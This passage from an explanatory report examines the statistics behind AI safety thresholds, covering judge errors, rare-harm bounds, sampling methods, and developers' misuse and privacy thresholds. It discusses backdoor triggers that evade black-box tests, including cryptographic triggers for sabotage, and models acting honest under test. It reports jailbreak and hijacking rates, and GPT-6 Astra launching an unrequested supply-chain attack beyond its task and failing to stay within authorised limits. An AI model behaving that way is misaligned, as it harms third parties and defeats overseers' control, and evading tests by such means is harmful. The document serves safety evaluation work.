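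The problem is worse for agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that divide a dangerous task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state before each one. In its example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. Those 40 failures are still compatible with a success rate of almost 9% per milestone.

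They then calculate how many attempts the agent could make in real use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures depend on the agent doing no better at a milestone in real use than it did from the prepared state, an assumption the test doesn't check.

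### Errors by the judge

So far, every calculation has assumed that the labels are correct. When a judge model does the labelling, the reported rate mixes real failures with false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives the standard relationship, which in words is:

reported rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the judge detects 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If the hypothetical model's true rate of unsafe answers is 0.2%, its measured rate is 0.9 × 0.2% + 1% × 99.8% ≈ 1.2%, and it fails the 1% threshold. The judge flags about 12 of every 1,000 answers, but only about 2 of those are unsafe. If the judge misses half of the unsafe answers and never flags a safe one, the same model's measured rate is 0.1%.

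False alarms are easier to fix than missed failures. Human reviewers can read the 12 flagged answers in an hour and discard the false alarms. To find missed failures, they have to read answers that the judge called safe. If 0.1% of those answers are missed failures, the reviewers need to read about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

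Checking the judge against human labels matters most when the model gets a perfect score. If the judge flags none of 1,000 answers, the 0.3% bound applies only to failures it can detect. The bound on all failures is 0.3% divided by the judge's detection rate, which is 0.6% if it catches half of them and 1.5% if it catches a fifth. Without human labels, the detection rate is unknown, so the test sets no bound on all failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions, reaches the same conclusion about a judge that reports 0%.

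With a set of human-labelled answers, testers can reverse the formula and estimate the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The correction depends on how accurately the judge's error rates are estimated. Suppose the 1% false-alarm rate comes from 5 mistakes on 500 safe answers. A 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. If the true rate is 0.3%, the corrected violation rate is about 0.95%, and if it is 2.3%, the corrected rate is below zero. The model could be far below the threshold or almost on it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the human-labelled set.

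#### How reliable the judges are

A judge's error rates may also change with its instructions. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this by showing judges records of AI agents' actions and a written safety policy. They kept the record the same and reworded the policy by changing the sentence structure, substituting synonyms, or moving the exceptions to the front. Three human annotators confirmed that each rewording kept the policy's meaning, so the verdict should not have changed.

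Weng and colleagues tested four small, inexpensive judges and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when a judge saw the same prompt again. Moving the exceptions changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond that background rate. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe, as it should have. The smallest effect of a more lenient policy was over three times the largest effect of an equivalent wording, so the figures don't support their claim that the judges react with comparable strength to meaningful and meaningless changes.

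The stronger evidence from Weng and colleagues concerns clear cases, on which the human labels agreed. Of the verdicts that changed, 18% to 43% involved a clear case and an equivalent policy. They call this share an upper bound because moving an exception can change a policy's emphasis. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol changed its verdicts no more often after a rewording than when it saw the same prompt again. Clear cases still made up 31% of its changes, but those changes were probably ordinary noise between runs.

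A developer can't apply the 9.1% directly to its own violation rate, because half of the records from the study's main dataset were ambiguous by design. A test in which nearly every answer is a plain refusal should be easier to judge. Still, a 1% threshold leaves little room for such changes. A developer could check for them by rerunning its judge with an equivalent policy, then publish both results.

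Automatic judges do worse when someone is attacking the model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels of responses to such attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were only slightly better than chance. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong answer.

However, people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. They judged 5,205 harmless and 1,437 harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for the two groups.) The study is therefore good evidence that judges raise many false alarms under attack, which makes models look less safe than they are. It can't measure how much harm judges miss, which is the error that leads to false passes.

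### Harm too rare for a clean test

Kaur also calculates when harm becomes too rare for a clean test to provide useful evidence. The method compares two possible violation rates, a worrying rate p and a lower rate rp. If r is 0.5, the lower rate is half the worrying one. After n clean answers, the odds in favour of the worrying rate change by this factor:

[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

A factor of 1 means that the test provided no evidence, and a factor of 0.5 means that it halved the odds. If testers can afford N prompts and want the factor to be at most τ, the smallest worrying rate they can test for is approximately:

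minimum rate ≈ −ln τ / (N × (1 − r))

With 100,000 prompts and both r and τ at 0.5, the minimum rate is 0.693 / 50,000, or about 1 in 72,000. For any rarer harm, 100,000 clean answers wouldn't halve the odds that the rate is p rather than half of p.

The proof is short and correct. As p shrinks, the factor gets closer to 1, and the limit on N keeps testers from compensating. But the result assumes independent trials, a fixed scoring rule, and only two possible rates. The minimum depends on how far apart those rates are, and it halves if the alternative to p is no harm at all. It rises if the stakes are higher. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator needs a factor of 0.01, which puts the minimum at about 1 in 11,000.

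Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and builds on a 1983 result. It is close to the rule of three, expressed as a change in odds. Developers can use it to calculate, before a test, whether a pass could be informative. A pass is more informative for common harms. If the worrying rate is 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts is evidence 1.4 times as strong as one harmful answer in a run of the same length. At 0.1%, the single harmful answer is 1.7 times as strong as the clean run.

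Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence per trial than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrative cases, a team of attackers breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign by this team provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean answers at a worrying rate of 0.1%. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it includes, because the attackers learn from each answer. To use this method, a developer has to measure how often its attackers succeed against a model it knows is unsafe. Kaur finds that almost no developer reports this success rate.

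#### When harm appears only in rare contexts

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers a model that behaves safely unless a request contains some trigger, such as an unusual language or a sign that the model is no longer in a test. Black-box testers see only the model's answers, so they can't distinguish this model from a safe one until they happen to use the trigger.

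Suppose testers draw m prompts at random. The trigger appears in a share ε of test prompts and a share δ of real requests, and L is the extra rate of harm when it appears. Srivastava proves that in the worse of the two cases, a safe model or a triggered one, the average error of any estimate is at least:

(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

If the trigger appears in 1 in 100,000 test prompts, a test of 10,000 prompts will miss it 90% of the time. If the trigger also appears in 10% of real requests and always causes harm, the average error is at least 2.3 percentage points, more than twice the hypothetical misuse threshold. The proof is valid for any test that uses a fixed sample of prompts, but it doesn't show that real models have such triggers.

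The result for adaptive testers, who choose each prompt after seeing the previous answers, is much weaker. Its lower limit on the error is (εL / 4) × (1 − mε), or about 2 in a million for the same example, which is negligible against a 1% threshold. The limit is so low because the triggers in the proof are placed at random, so on average they are as rare in use as in the test. The proof also requires real requests to be too varied for the testers to cover a meaningful share of them, a condition the theorem doesn't state.

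Srivastava gets a stronger result by assuming that the trigger depends on a secret cryptographic function. Whoever holds the key can then set off the harmful behaviour every time, while no tester with realistic computing power can find it. This seriously limits tests for deliberate sabotage but has little bearing on accidental failures. The result also does not hold if the testers can compute the function themselves.

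The paper proposes looking inside the model for signs of the trigger as a remedy, but the calculation requires samples of real requests, which a developer may not have before release.

### Estimating rare harm without millions of prompts

Most tests collect one answer to each prompt, but a language model chooses its words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful response. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

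Brute-force sampling on this scale is expensive, so the researchers used importance sampling, a method for estimating the probability of rare events. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then sampled answers from the unsafe version and corrected for its bias by weighting each harmful answer:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

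The estimated risk is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples. In a simplified example, the original model gives harmful answers once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives them once in 10. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.001. A sample of 500 answers from the unsafe version will contain about 50 harmful ones, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The original model would probably give no harmful answers in 500 tries.

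Angell and colleagues found that this method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But they could check it against only 10,000 ordinary samples per request, too few to confirm estimates of risks far below 1 in 10,000. The estimate will also usually be too low if the unsafe version rarely gives a kind of harmful answer that the original model does give, and this error is hard to detect from the results.

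They also asked another model to reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to defeat the safety training. The table shows the estimated risk for one of these requests, which asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes.

| Model | Risk with the original wording | Risk with the worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | about 1 in a million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 1 in 8 million | 28% |
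| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

The last column shows the worst rewording, so a typical one would change the risk less. But finding the worst of 25 ordinary phrasings doesn't take an expert attacker. A test that used only the original wording could show almost no risk for a request that the model often answers when it is reworded.

Angell and colleagues then used the risks in one part of their data to predict the worst risk in the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the researchers had split the reworded requests at random, so different wordings of the same request could end up in both parts. The accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that the method works for requests on new subjects. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which developers have and most outsiders don't. The experiments used small models that answered single prompts, without lengthy reasoning or tools.

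### Stopping a test early

The bounds above assume that testers choose the number of prompts in advance, but testers often watch the results and stop when the answer seems clear. This makes an ordinary statistical test invalid, because each look at the data is another opportunity for the model to pass by chance. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues explain in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) that someone who keeps checking an ordinary test will eventually reject the starting assumption even if it is true.

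The testers use a test that remains valid whenever they stop. It works like a series of bets against the assumption that the violation rate is at least 1%, starting with $1 of imaginary money. The payouts are set so that the testers can't expect to make money if the assumption is true. In that case, their chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. If they reach $20, they can stop and reject the assumption at 95% confidence.

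For the misuse row, the testers might bet that the true rate is 0.2%. Each safe answer multiplies their money by 0.998 / 0.99, a gain of about 0.8%. Each unsafe answer multiplies it by 0.002 / 0.01, a loss of 80%. They need 373 safe answers in a row to reach $20. A fixed-length test needs only 299, but it doesn't let them stop at any time. Each unsafe answer means they need about 200 more safe ones. With two unsafe answers early on, they would reach $20 after about 775 prompts and could skip the rest.

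The guarantee applies to one continuous record, so a developer who discards a bad run and starts again loses it.

Zhou and colleagues designed their method for audits in which testers search for weak points instead of drawing prompts at random, so such an audit can't estimate the average violation rate. It can test the assumption that the model performs acceptably for every sufficiently large group of requests against the assumption that the auditor's strategy will eventually find a group for which it doesn't. In some of their experiments, 20 observations were enough to reach a conclusion.

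If the data contradict the assumption about the auditor, the model has passed that audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing certifies the model as a whole only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find a weak group whenever one exists. Some strategies meet this condition given unlimited time, including random sampling combined with a statistical model that learns where failures occur. Time before a release is limited, so a developer would also need to show that the auditor searched for long enough.

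## Misuse thresholds

The misuse row on the invented sheet shows how often a model answers dangerous requests. A developer could instead measure what the model can do with its safeguards off, or how much it helps someone trying to cause harm. A model can do well on one of these indicators and badly on another.

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (August 2025) reports results from two misuse tests of a coding model. Without safeguards, the model scored 28.7% on a test of practical virology, above the 22.1% that human experts score. Its answer rate for requests to help with serious crimes, including making weapons, was 0.00 with the safeguards on, even when testers added jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training.

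These results are compatible because the first is about what information the model contains and the second is about who can access it. Neither result shows whether a would-be attacker would get further with the model than with a textbook and a search engine.

### What the model can do

Testers measure a model's capability with its safeguards off, and the result depends on how well they elicit it. A high score is hard to dispute because the model did the task, but a low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Weak elicitation can therefore make a model appear to be below a misuse threshold that it has crossed.

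A model's score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that runs the model through a task and manages the information it works with. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores on the same day for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and 99.9% with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

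The same gap could appear in a test of hacking or virology, although ARC-AGI-3 itself doesn't test anything dangerous. If the threshold were 80%, the first harness would put the model well below it and the second would put it far above. Running more trials with the first harness would make the testers more confident in the lower number without revealing the mistake.

The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, which is reasonable for ranking models. A misuse threshold test should use the higher figure, because attackers will use whatever harness works best. A developer who reports that a model is below a capability threshold should describe the tools, the number of attempts and any extra training that the testers used. If the weights are downloadable, it is essential that testers include extra training, since anyone who has the weights can do it too.

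According to xAI's card, the company tested for dangerous capabilities in a harness with search because it expected tools to improve the results, but it used a near-release version of the model. It also ran its honesty test without a harness, although it designed the model to work inside one.

### How much the model helps a person

Uplift is a more direct indicator of harm than the other two, but measuring it takes people, time and often a laboratory. Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of uplift in February 2026. They asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, while the other had only the internet.

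The main endpoint was completing the whole workflow. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

This is weak evidence that the models gave no help or got in the way, because two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.22 to 2.8, so the result is compatible with anything from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to a near tripling.

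The trial was also too small to reliably detect even a large effect on this endpoint. If the true effect of the models were to double the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. Finding it 80% of the time would have required more than 600 participants.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the results for the individual tasks, where successes were more common. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weak evidence that the models helped, because the interval includes no effect and a lower chance of success, as well as a chance more than two and a half times as high. The researchers did this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the endpoint they had chosen in advance.

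The conclusion a developer could draw depends on where the burden of proof lies. If the threshold is a doubling of the success rate, the interval includes values above and below 2, so the model passes if testers initially assume it is acceptable but doesn't pass if they initially assume it is over the threshold. Under Raman and colleagues' definition of a substantial increase, which depends on what a study can detect, the trial's small size would itself help the model pass.

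Even a precise result would have covered only some of the people a threshold is meant to stop. A trained biologist might benefit much more from a model than a novice, who may not know what to ask or when to distrust its answers, or might benefit much less because they need less help. The models tested were also more than six months old when the results came out. A developer who plans to release a new model every few months can't easily wait for a trial like this one, so most rely on capability tests as a substitute for measuring uplift.

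The trial gives a reason to be careful with that substitution, because a model can beat experts at answering questions about laboratory work without making novices much better at doing it. If a model produces no useful information about a task even under thorough elicitation, it probably offers little uplift, but a high score doesn't measure how much uplift it offers.

### How often the model answers

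Of the three indicators, the answer rate takes the least effort to measure, and it describes the product that customers use. It is also the easiest to reduce to near zero, because it depends heavily on the form of the requests. According to xAI's model card, the coding model answered none of the harmful requests in ordinary conversation. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out malicious tasks with tools, the answer rate was 17% without any jailbreak. On AgentDojo, which measures how often an attacker can hijack a model during a legitimate task, attacks succeeded 26.9% of the time.

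xAI built the model to act as an agent, so the other two figures are more relevant than the first, which on its own would make the safeguards look nearly perfect.

All three results also depend on a fixed instruction that reminds the model of xAI's safety policy. The company inserts it in every test and deployment, so the tests are realistic for a model that runs on xAI's servers. The results wouldn't apply to a copy run without the instruction. Readers also can't calculate an upper confidence bound for the 0.00, because the card doesn't give the number of requests.

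### What five companies use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind define their main misuse thresholds by the help a model gives an attacker. OpenAI sets out its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, which it revised in April 2025. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI plans to rewrite the framework. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to the expected-harm model because its thresholds refer directly to expected harm.

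xAI now relies on a judgement about the risk that remains after safeguards. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its models' weights, published a summary of its policy in December 2026. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, it sorts models into three levels by comparing them with other companies' models.

| Developer | Basis of the threshold | A model reaches it when |
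|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" for biology and chemistry | uplift | it gives novices meaningful help towards a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Anthropic, "CB-2" | uplift | it would significantly help attackers to produce novel chemical or biological weapons |
| Google DeepMind, first level for mass-casualty weapons | uplift and expected harm | it helps attackers with low or medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
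| xAI | remaining risk | the company judges the remaining risk unacceptable |
| DeepSeek, L2 and L3 | relative capability | it matches the strongest open-weight model (L2) or the global frontier (L3) |

These thresholds are defined in words rather than numbers. Developers use benchmark scores to decide whether a model has reached one, but someone has to judge which score amounts to "meaningful" or "significant" help. Google DeepMind adds a margin by setting alert thresholds on its tests, which are meant to warn the company before a model reaches the capability level itself.

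Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how much a threshold's wording can leave open to interpretation. The company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet concluded that it hadn't crossed the CB-2 threshold. Both findings can be true, because CB-2 is about novel weapons and an attacker can get significant help with a known one. But an outsider who accepted every test result could still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

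When a model crosses a capability threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards, and it can still release the model once it judges them sufficient. So readers need to know whether a statement that a model "met our misuse thresholds" is about its capability or its safeguards.

#### DeepSeek's relative levels

As IT之家 summarises the policy, DeepSeek may offer an L1 model as a service and publish its weights if the model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model on comparable benchmarks. An L2 model has reached that standard but is below the global frontier. Before releasing one, the company must check it against its red lines (its limits on acceptable risk), apply strict protections and obtain explicit approval. To publish the weights, it must also test the model without guardrails and consider a staged release. DeepSeek may not publish the weights of an L3 model, which matches or exceeds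 the frontier, unless it can show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines and record this internally.

The rule for L1 is based on marginal risk, since people can already download a better model. It takes little work to apply and concentrates testing on the models most likely to bring something new. Its weakness is that the baseline moves, because each L2 release can raise the L1 threshold for later models. If the strongest open-weight model were already dangerous, a slightly weaker one could be dangerous too and still be L1.

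Ranking models by general capability also hides differences between tasks, because a model that is weaker overall may be stronger at one dangerous task. xAI's coding model did worse than human experts at finding errors in biological protocols (19.9% against 38.4%) but better than experts at troubleshooting virology experiments.

The requirement to test L2 models without guardrails is the strongest part of the policy. An evaluation of V4 Pro that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, shows why it matters. According to Hoje Macau's *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação* (2026), Concordia found the August version substantially safer than the April one, but warned that the improvement came from safeguards that malicious users with enough technical knowledge could bypass. A lower answer rate is therefore little reassurance about the downloadable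 version, whose risk depends mainly on what the model can do.

Publishing a policy and an outside evaluation is a change for DeepSeek. The South China Morning Post's earlier article *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* described the company's internal tests for frontier risks and noted that Chinese companies didn't announce their findings.

### xAI's numerical thresholds

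For about ten months, xAI had numerical thresholds that outsiders could compare with a result. The other four companies' main thresholds lack such numbers. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August 2025, set two conditions for deploying a model. The first, on misuse, was that the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions, which xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

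The second condition was about loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct an AI system. The model's dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says about the same thing when asked neutrally and when pressured to lie. In one question, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A response counts as dishonest if it explicitly contradicts a belief the model holds consistently.

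The framework also named four benchmarks for dangerous knowledge and hacking skill but gave no pass mark for any of them. xAI said it planned to add more thresholds later. It also left itself some discretion, writing that the benefits of a release might conceivably outweigh the risks found with a particular benchmark. Its example was giving trusted defenders a model with dangerous hacking skills.

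#### The coding model

Six days later, xAI updated the card for Grok Code Fast 1. The model's dishonesty rate on MASK was 71.9%, above the 50% limit. xAI released the model anyway and concluded that it presented a low overall risk of malicious use and loss of control.

The company gave two reasons. It said the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than xAI's larger model, Grok 4, in every category it measured, so the release did not "meaningfully change the risk landscape". It also said the model was for coding and that it didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the MASK results "do not currently pose serious concerns". xAI suggested that the high rate might come from safety training that taught the model to answer every query that didn't express a clear intent to do something prohibited.

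Critics replied that the framework contained no such exceptions. It required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2, whatever the model's capabilities or intended use, and xAI hadn't acknowledged that the model failed to meet this requirement. The critics also found it strange to treat agentic coding as a reason for less concern about loss of control, since coding agents take more actions on a computer than ordinary chatbots do.

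xAI's reasons are not absurd. Expected harm does depend on how many people use a model and what it can do, and a weak model that lies about mammoths is unlikely to escape anyone's control. But the company gave no estimate of how widely people would use the model, and it ran its usual tests precisely because people could use it as a general chatbot. The comparison with Grok 4 has the moving-baseline problem again, because it takes for granted that Grok 4 was acceptable. If capability and use were supposed to matter, xAI could have put them into the condition a week earlier. Once it introduced them after seeing the result, the number no longer decided anything.

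#### Whether the thresholds were any good

The critics' deeper objection was that passing would have meant very little. MASK measures whether a model lies when its instructions push it towards a particular answer, but the threshold is meant to guard against a model that pursues its own aims. Such a model might behave honestly throughout a test to win trust. Many of MASK's questions are also easy to recognise as a test.

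They thought a 50% limit on lying was far too high. The remaining answers include evasions and refusals as well as honest ones, so a model could pass while being honest much less than half the time. An earlier model, Grok 2, lied in 63% of cases and was honest in 14%.

If MASK measures almost nothing about loss of control, as this criticism implies, then the coding model's bad score is also weak evidence that the model was dangerous. The episode is better evidence about the threshold, which xAI chose without showing any connection to harm and then set aside when it became inconvenient.

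xAI didn't derive its misuse threshold, an answer rate of 1 in 20 on restricted queries, from an acceptable level of harm. At that rate, someone who asks 20 different restricted questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, if the outcomes are independent. Critics pointed out that xAI hadn't specified whether the rate included jailbreaks. They also argued that an average over a fixed list is the wrong measure, because an attacker who finds one jailbreak that works on every query can keep using it. One critic reported that Grok 4 still gave instructions for making a nerve agent after xAI had published answer rates near zero.

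xAI also didn't report whether the coding model met this threshold. The 0.00 on the model's card comes from xAI's standard set of requests about serious crimes, and xAI didn't say that this set was the same as the questions it had developed with SecureBio. The limit didn't apply to AgentHarm, where the 17% result was more than three times as high.

In September 2025 xAI released Grok 4 Fast, and its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) again described the overall risk as low. The model was slightly under the MASK limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page for customers of its cloud service, gives a dishonesty rate of 0.47. The stricter rule compares the upper confidence bound with the threshold, so the result would depend on the number of questions. With 1,000 independent questions the bound would be about 49.6%, which would pass, and with 500 it would be about 50.7%, which would fail.

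#### The framework of June 2026

The first rewrite, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (30 December 2025), adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk but kept both limits, 1 in 20 and 1 in 2.

Neither appears in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June. xAI now estimates the probability and severity of each risk, reviews "risk tiers" for each category, and adds a safety margin. It doesn't publish the tiers or the size of the margin. The final decision is "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were. The company promises to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it may restrict some features to trusted users to make the risks acceptable.

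This description of how to assess misuse is better in several ways. It covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons and hacking, lists uplift studies and expert attacks among the possible methods, and doesn't use one benchmark to represent a whole category of risk. But nobody outside the company could now compare a published score with a published limit, as the critics did in 2025 when they found that the model had failed.

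The company changed its name to SpaceXAI in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). It still runs the honesty test, but there is no longer a threshold to compare a model's results with. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* includes a version of the test called MASK-Rectified, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes MASK results that the company corrected five days after it first published the card.

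### OpenAI's Critical classification for Astra

By contrast, OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the company's highest threshold and released the model two days later. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels for hacking ability. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development.

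OpenAI went from High to Critical, the upper level, in about seven months. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution. On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical, and it paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger security controls, as Reuters reported that month. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named the model as OpenAI's first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

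According to the August announcement, OpenAI tightened its controls when it could no longer show that Astra was not Critical, rather than waiting for proof that it was. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, because a small or badly elicited test can't satisfy the rule just by failing to find Critical capability. OpenAI still made this decision itself, about its own model, under a definition it had written.

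The rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. OpenAI planned to extend it over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and to developers. According to Axios, only a small group of testers would get the full hacking capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI plans to loosen those restrictions for some users through a programme called Daybreak.

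So the threshold determined the conditions of release, not whether OpenAI would release the model. This is defensible because a model that can find flaws in critical systems can also help the people who repair them. But OpenAI then can't base any claim about harm on what the model is unable to do. Safety depends entirely on refusals and filters for the public version, and on the vetting of users for the full version. Vetting is also the factor with the least evidence in the cyber estimate by Anterola and colleagues.

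A test by the UK's AI Security Institute points to a risk that none of the three misuse indicators would record. The institute set tasks for a pre-release version of Astra in a simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported in September that the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they depend on, in 29.2% of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. Nobody had asked for the attack, so an answer rate for dangerous requests wouldn't count it, and its targets were outside the scope of the task. Because the filters were off, the attack rates don't describe the product customers use.

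In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

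## Privacy thresholds

The privacy row on the invented sheet shows 0 verbatim extractions in 10,000 attempts, against a threshold of 0.1%. This test covers only one way a model can expose people, by reproducing personal details from its training text.

A model can also reveal that a person's record was in the training data, which is sensitive if the data came from a psychiatric hospital. It can infer an unstated fact about someone, such as an illness, from other information about them. And it can leak what users type, for example when a chatbot with a memory feature mentions a user's divorce in a job application it is helping to write.

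### Extraction rate

Testers measure an extraction rate by giving the model the beginning of a training passage and checking whether it produces the rest. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the prompt is usually 50 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and most studies count only an exact match with the next 50 tokens.

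A test that requires an exact match records no extraction if the model gets a person's name, address and phone number right but changes a comma. The measured extraction rate also depends on prompt length, since longer prompts tend to draw out more memorised text. A developer can therefore lower the rate by using shorter prompts, without changing the model.

Testers can also make the opposite mistake and count text as memorised when the model guessed it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) repeated an earlier demonstration in which Llama 2 13B, an older open model, reproduced a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same procedure also made the model produce a statement from the 2026 NBA Finals, which the model can't have memorised because its training data ended long before. The procedure therefore doesn't prove that the model memorised the Gretzky line. Testers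 need to run the same test on text from outside the training data and compare how often the model reproduces each kind of text.

Early attackers extracted hundreds of passages from language models, some rare and sensitive. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises later research, which found that larger models reproduce more training text and that repeated passages are easier to extract. Researchers also bypassed commercial chatbots' safeguards to extract training text, and reconstructed some books almost completely from models with downloadable weights.

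*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reported near-verbatim book text from commercial models. The researchers didn't know what was in the training data, so they relied on passages too long and distinctive for a model to produce by chance. Outsiders can't easily do the same for a phone number, which is short enough that a match might be a coincidence, but the developer can check whether the number is in the training data.

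*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, and warns that these are averages for particular models, datasets and procedures. If a model could reproduce 0.1% of its training passages, testing 10,000 of them at random would extract about 10, whereas the invented sheet reports none.

### What an average hides

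Suppose the training data contains personal details of a million people. Most people's details appear once, and the model practically never reproduces them. For 20 people, hundreds of websites copied the same details, and the model completes them 99% of the time. The average extraction rate is:

20 × 0.99 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.002%

Suppose a model will reveal personal data about 20 people out of a million. The extraction rate is 0.002%, about a fiftieth of the threshold. If the testers pick 10,000 of the million people at random, they have an 82% chance of missing all 20. If they happen to include one, they will probably record 1 extraction in 10,000 attempts, or 0.01%, and the model will still pass.

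Testing all million people would not change the verdict, because their true average risk is also below the threshold. A 0.1% threshold on average risk would allow near-certain exposure for about 1,000 of them. The upper confidence bound has the same weakness, since it limits only the average risk and not the risk to any one person.

A better test would look for personal details that appear repeatedly in the training data and report the highest extraction rate for any person. A developer can calculate this rate without sampling thousands of answers, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the chance that the model will reproduce it exactly from a given prompt. Near-verbatim copies are harder to assess because there are so many possible variants.

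The developer then has to consider how many times an attacker can try. A passage with a 0.1% chance of appearing in one answer has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 answers.

### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, the attacker has a person's record and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it. The attacker checks whether the model's predictions are more confident for that record than for similar records that were not in its training data.

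Average accuracy is a poor indicator of privacy risk. For example, an attacker might try to tell 1,000 people in the training data from 1,000 people outside it. If the attacker identifies 10 of the people in the data with certainty and guesses about everyone else, they will be right about 50.3% of the time. That is close to the 50% expected from chance, even though the attack has exposed 10 people.

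Researchers therefore fix a low false-positive rate, the share of people outside the data whom the attack wrongly flags. They then measure the true-positive rate, the share of people in the data whom it correctly flags. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack can wrongly flag at most 1 in 1,000 people outside the data.

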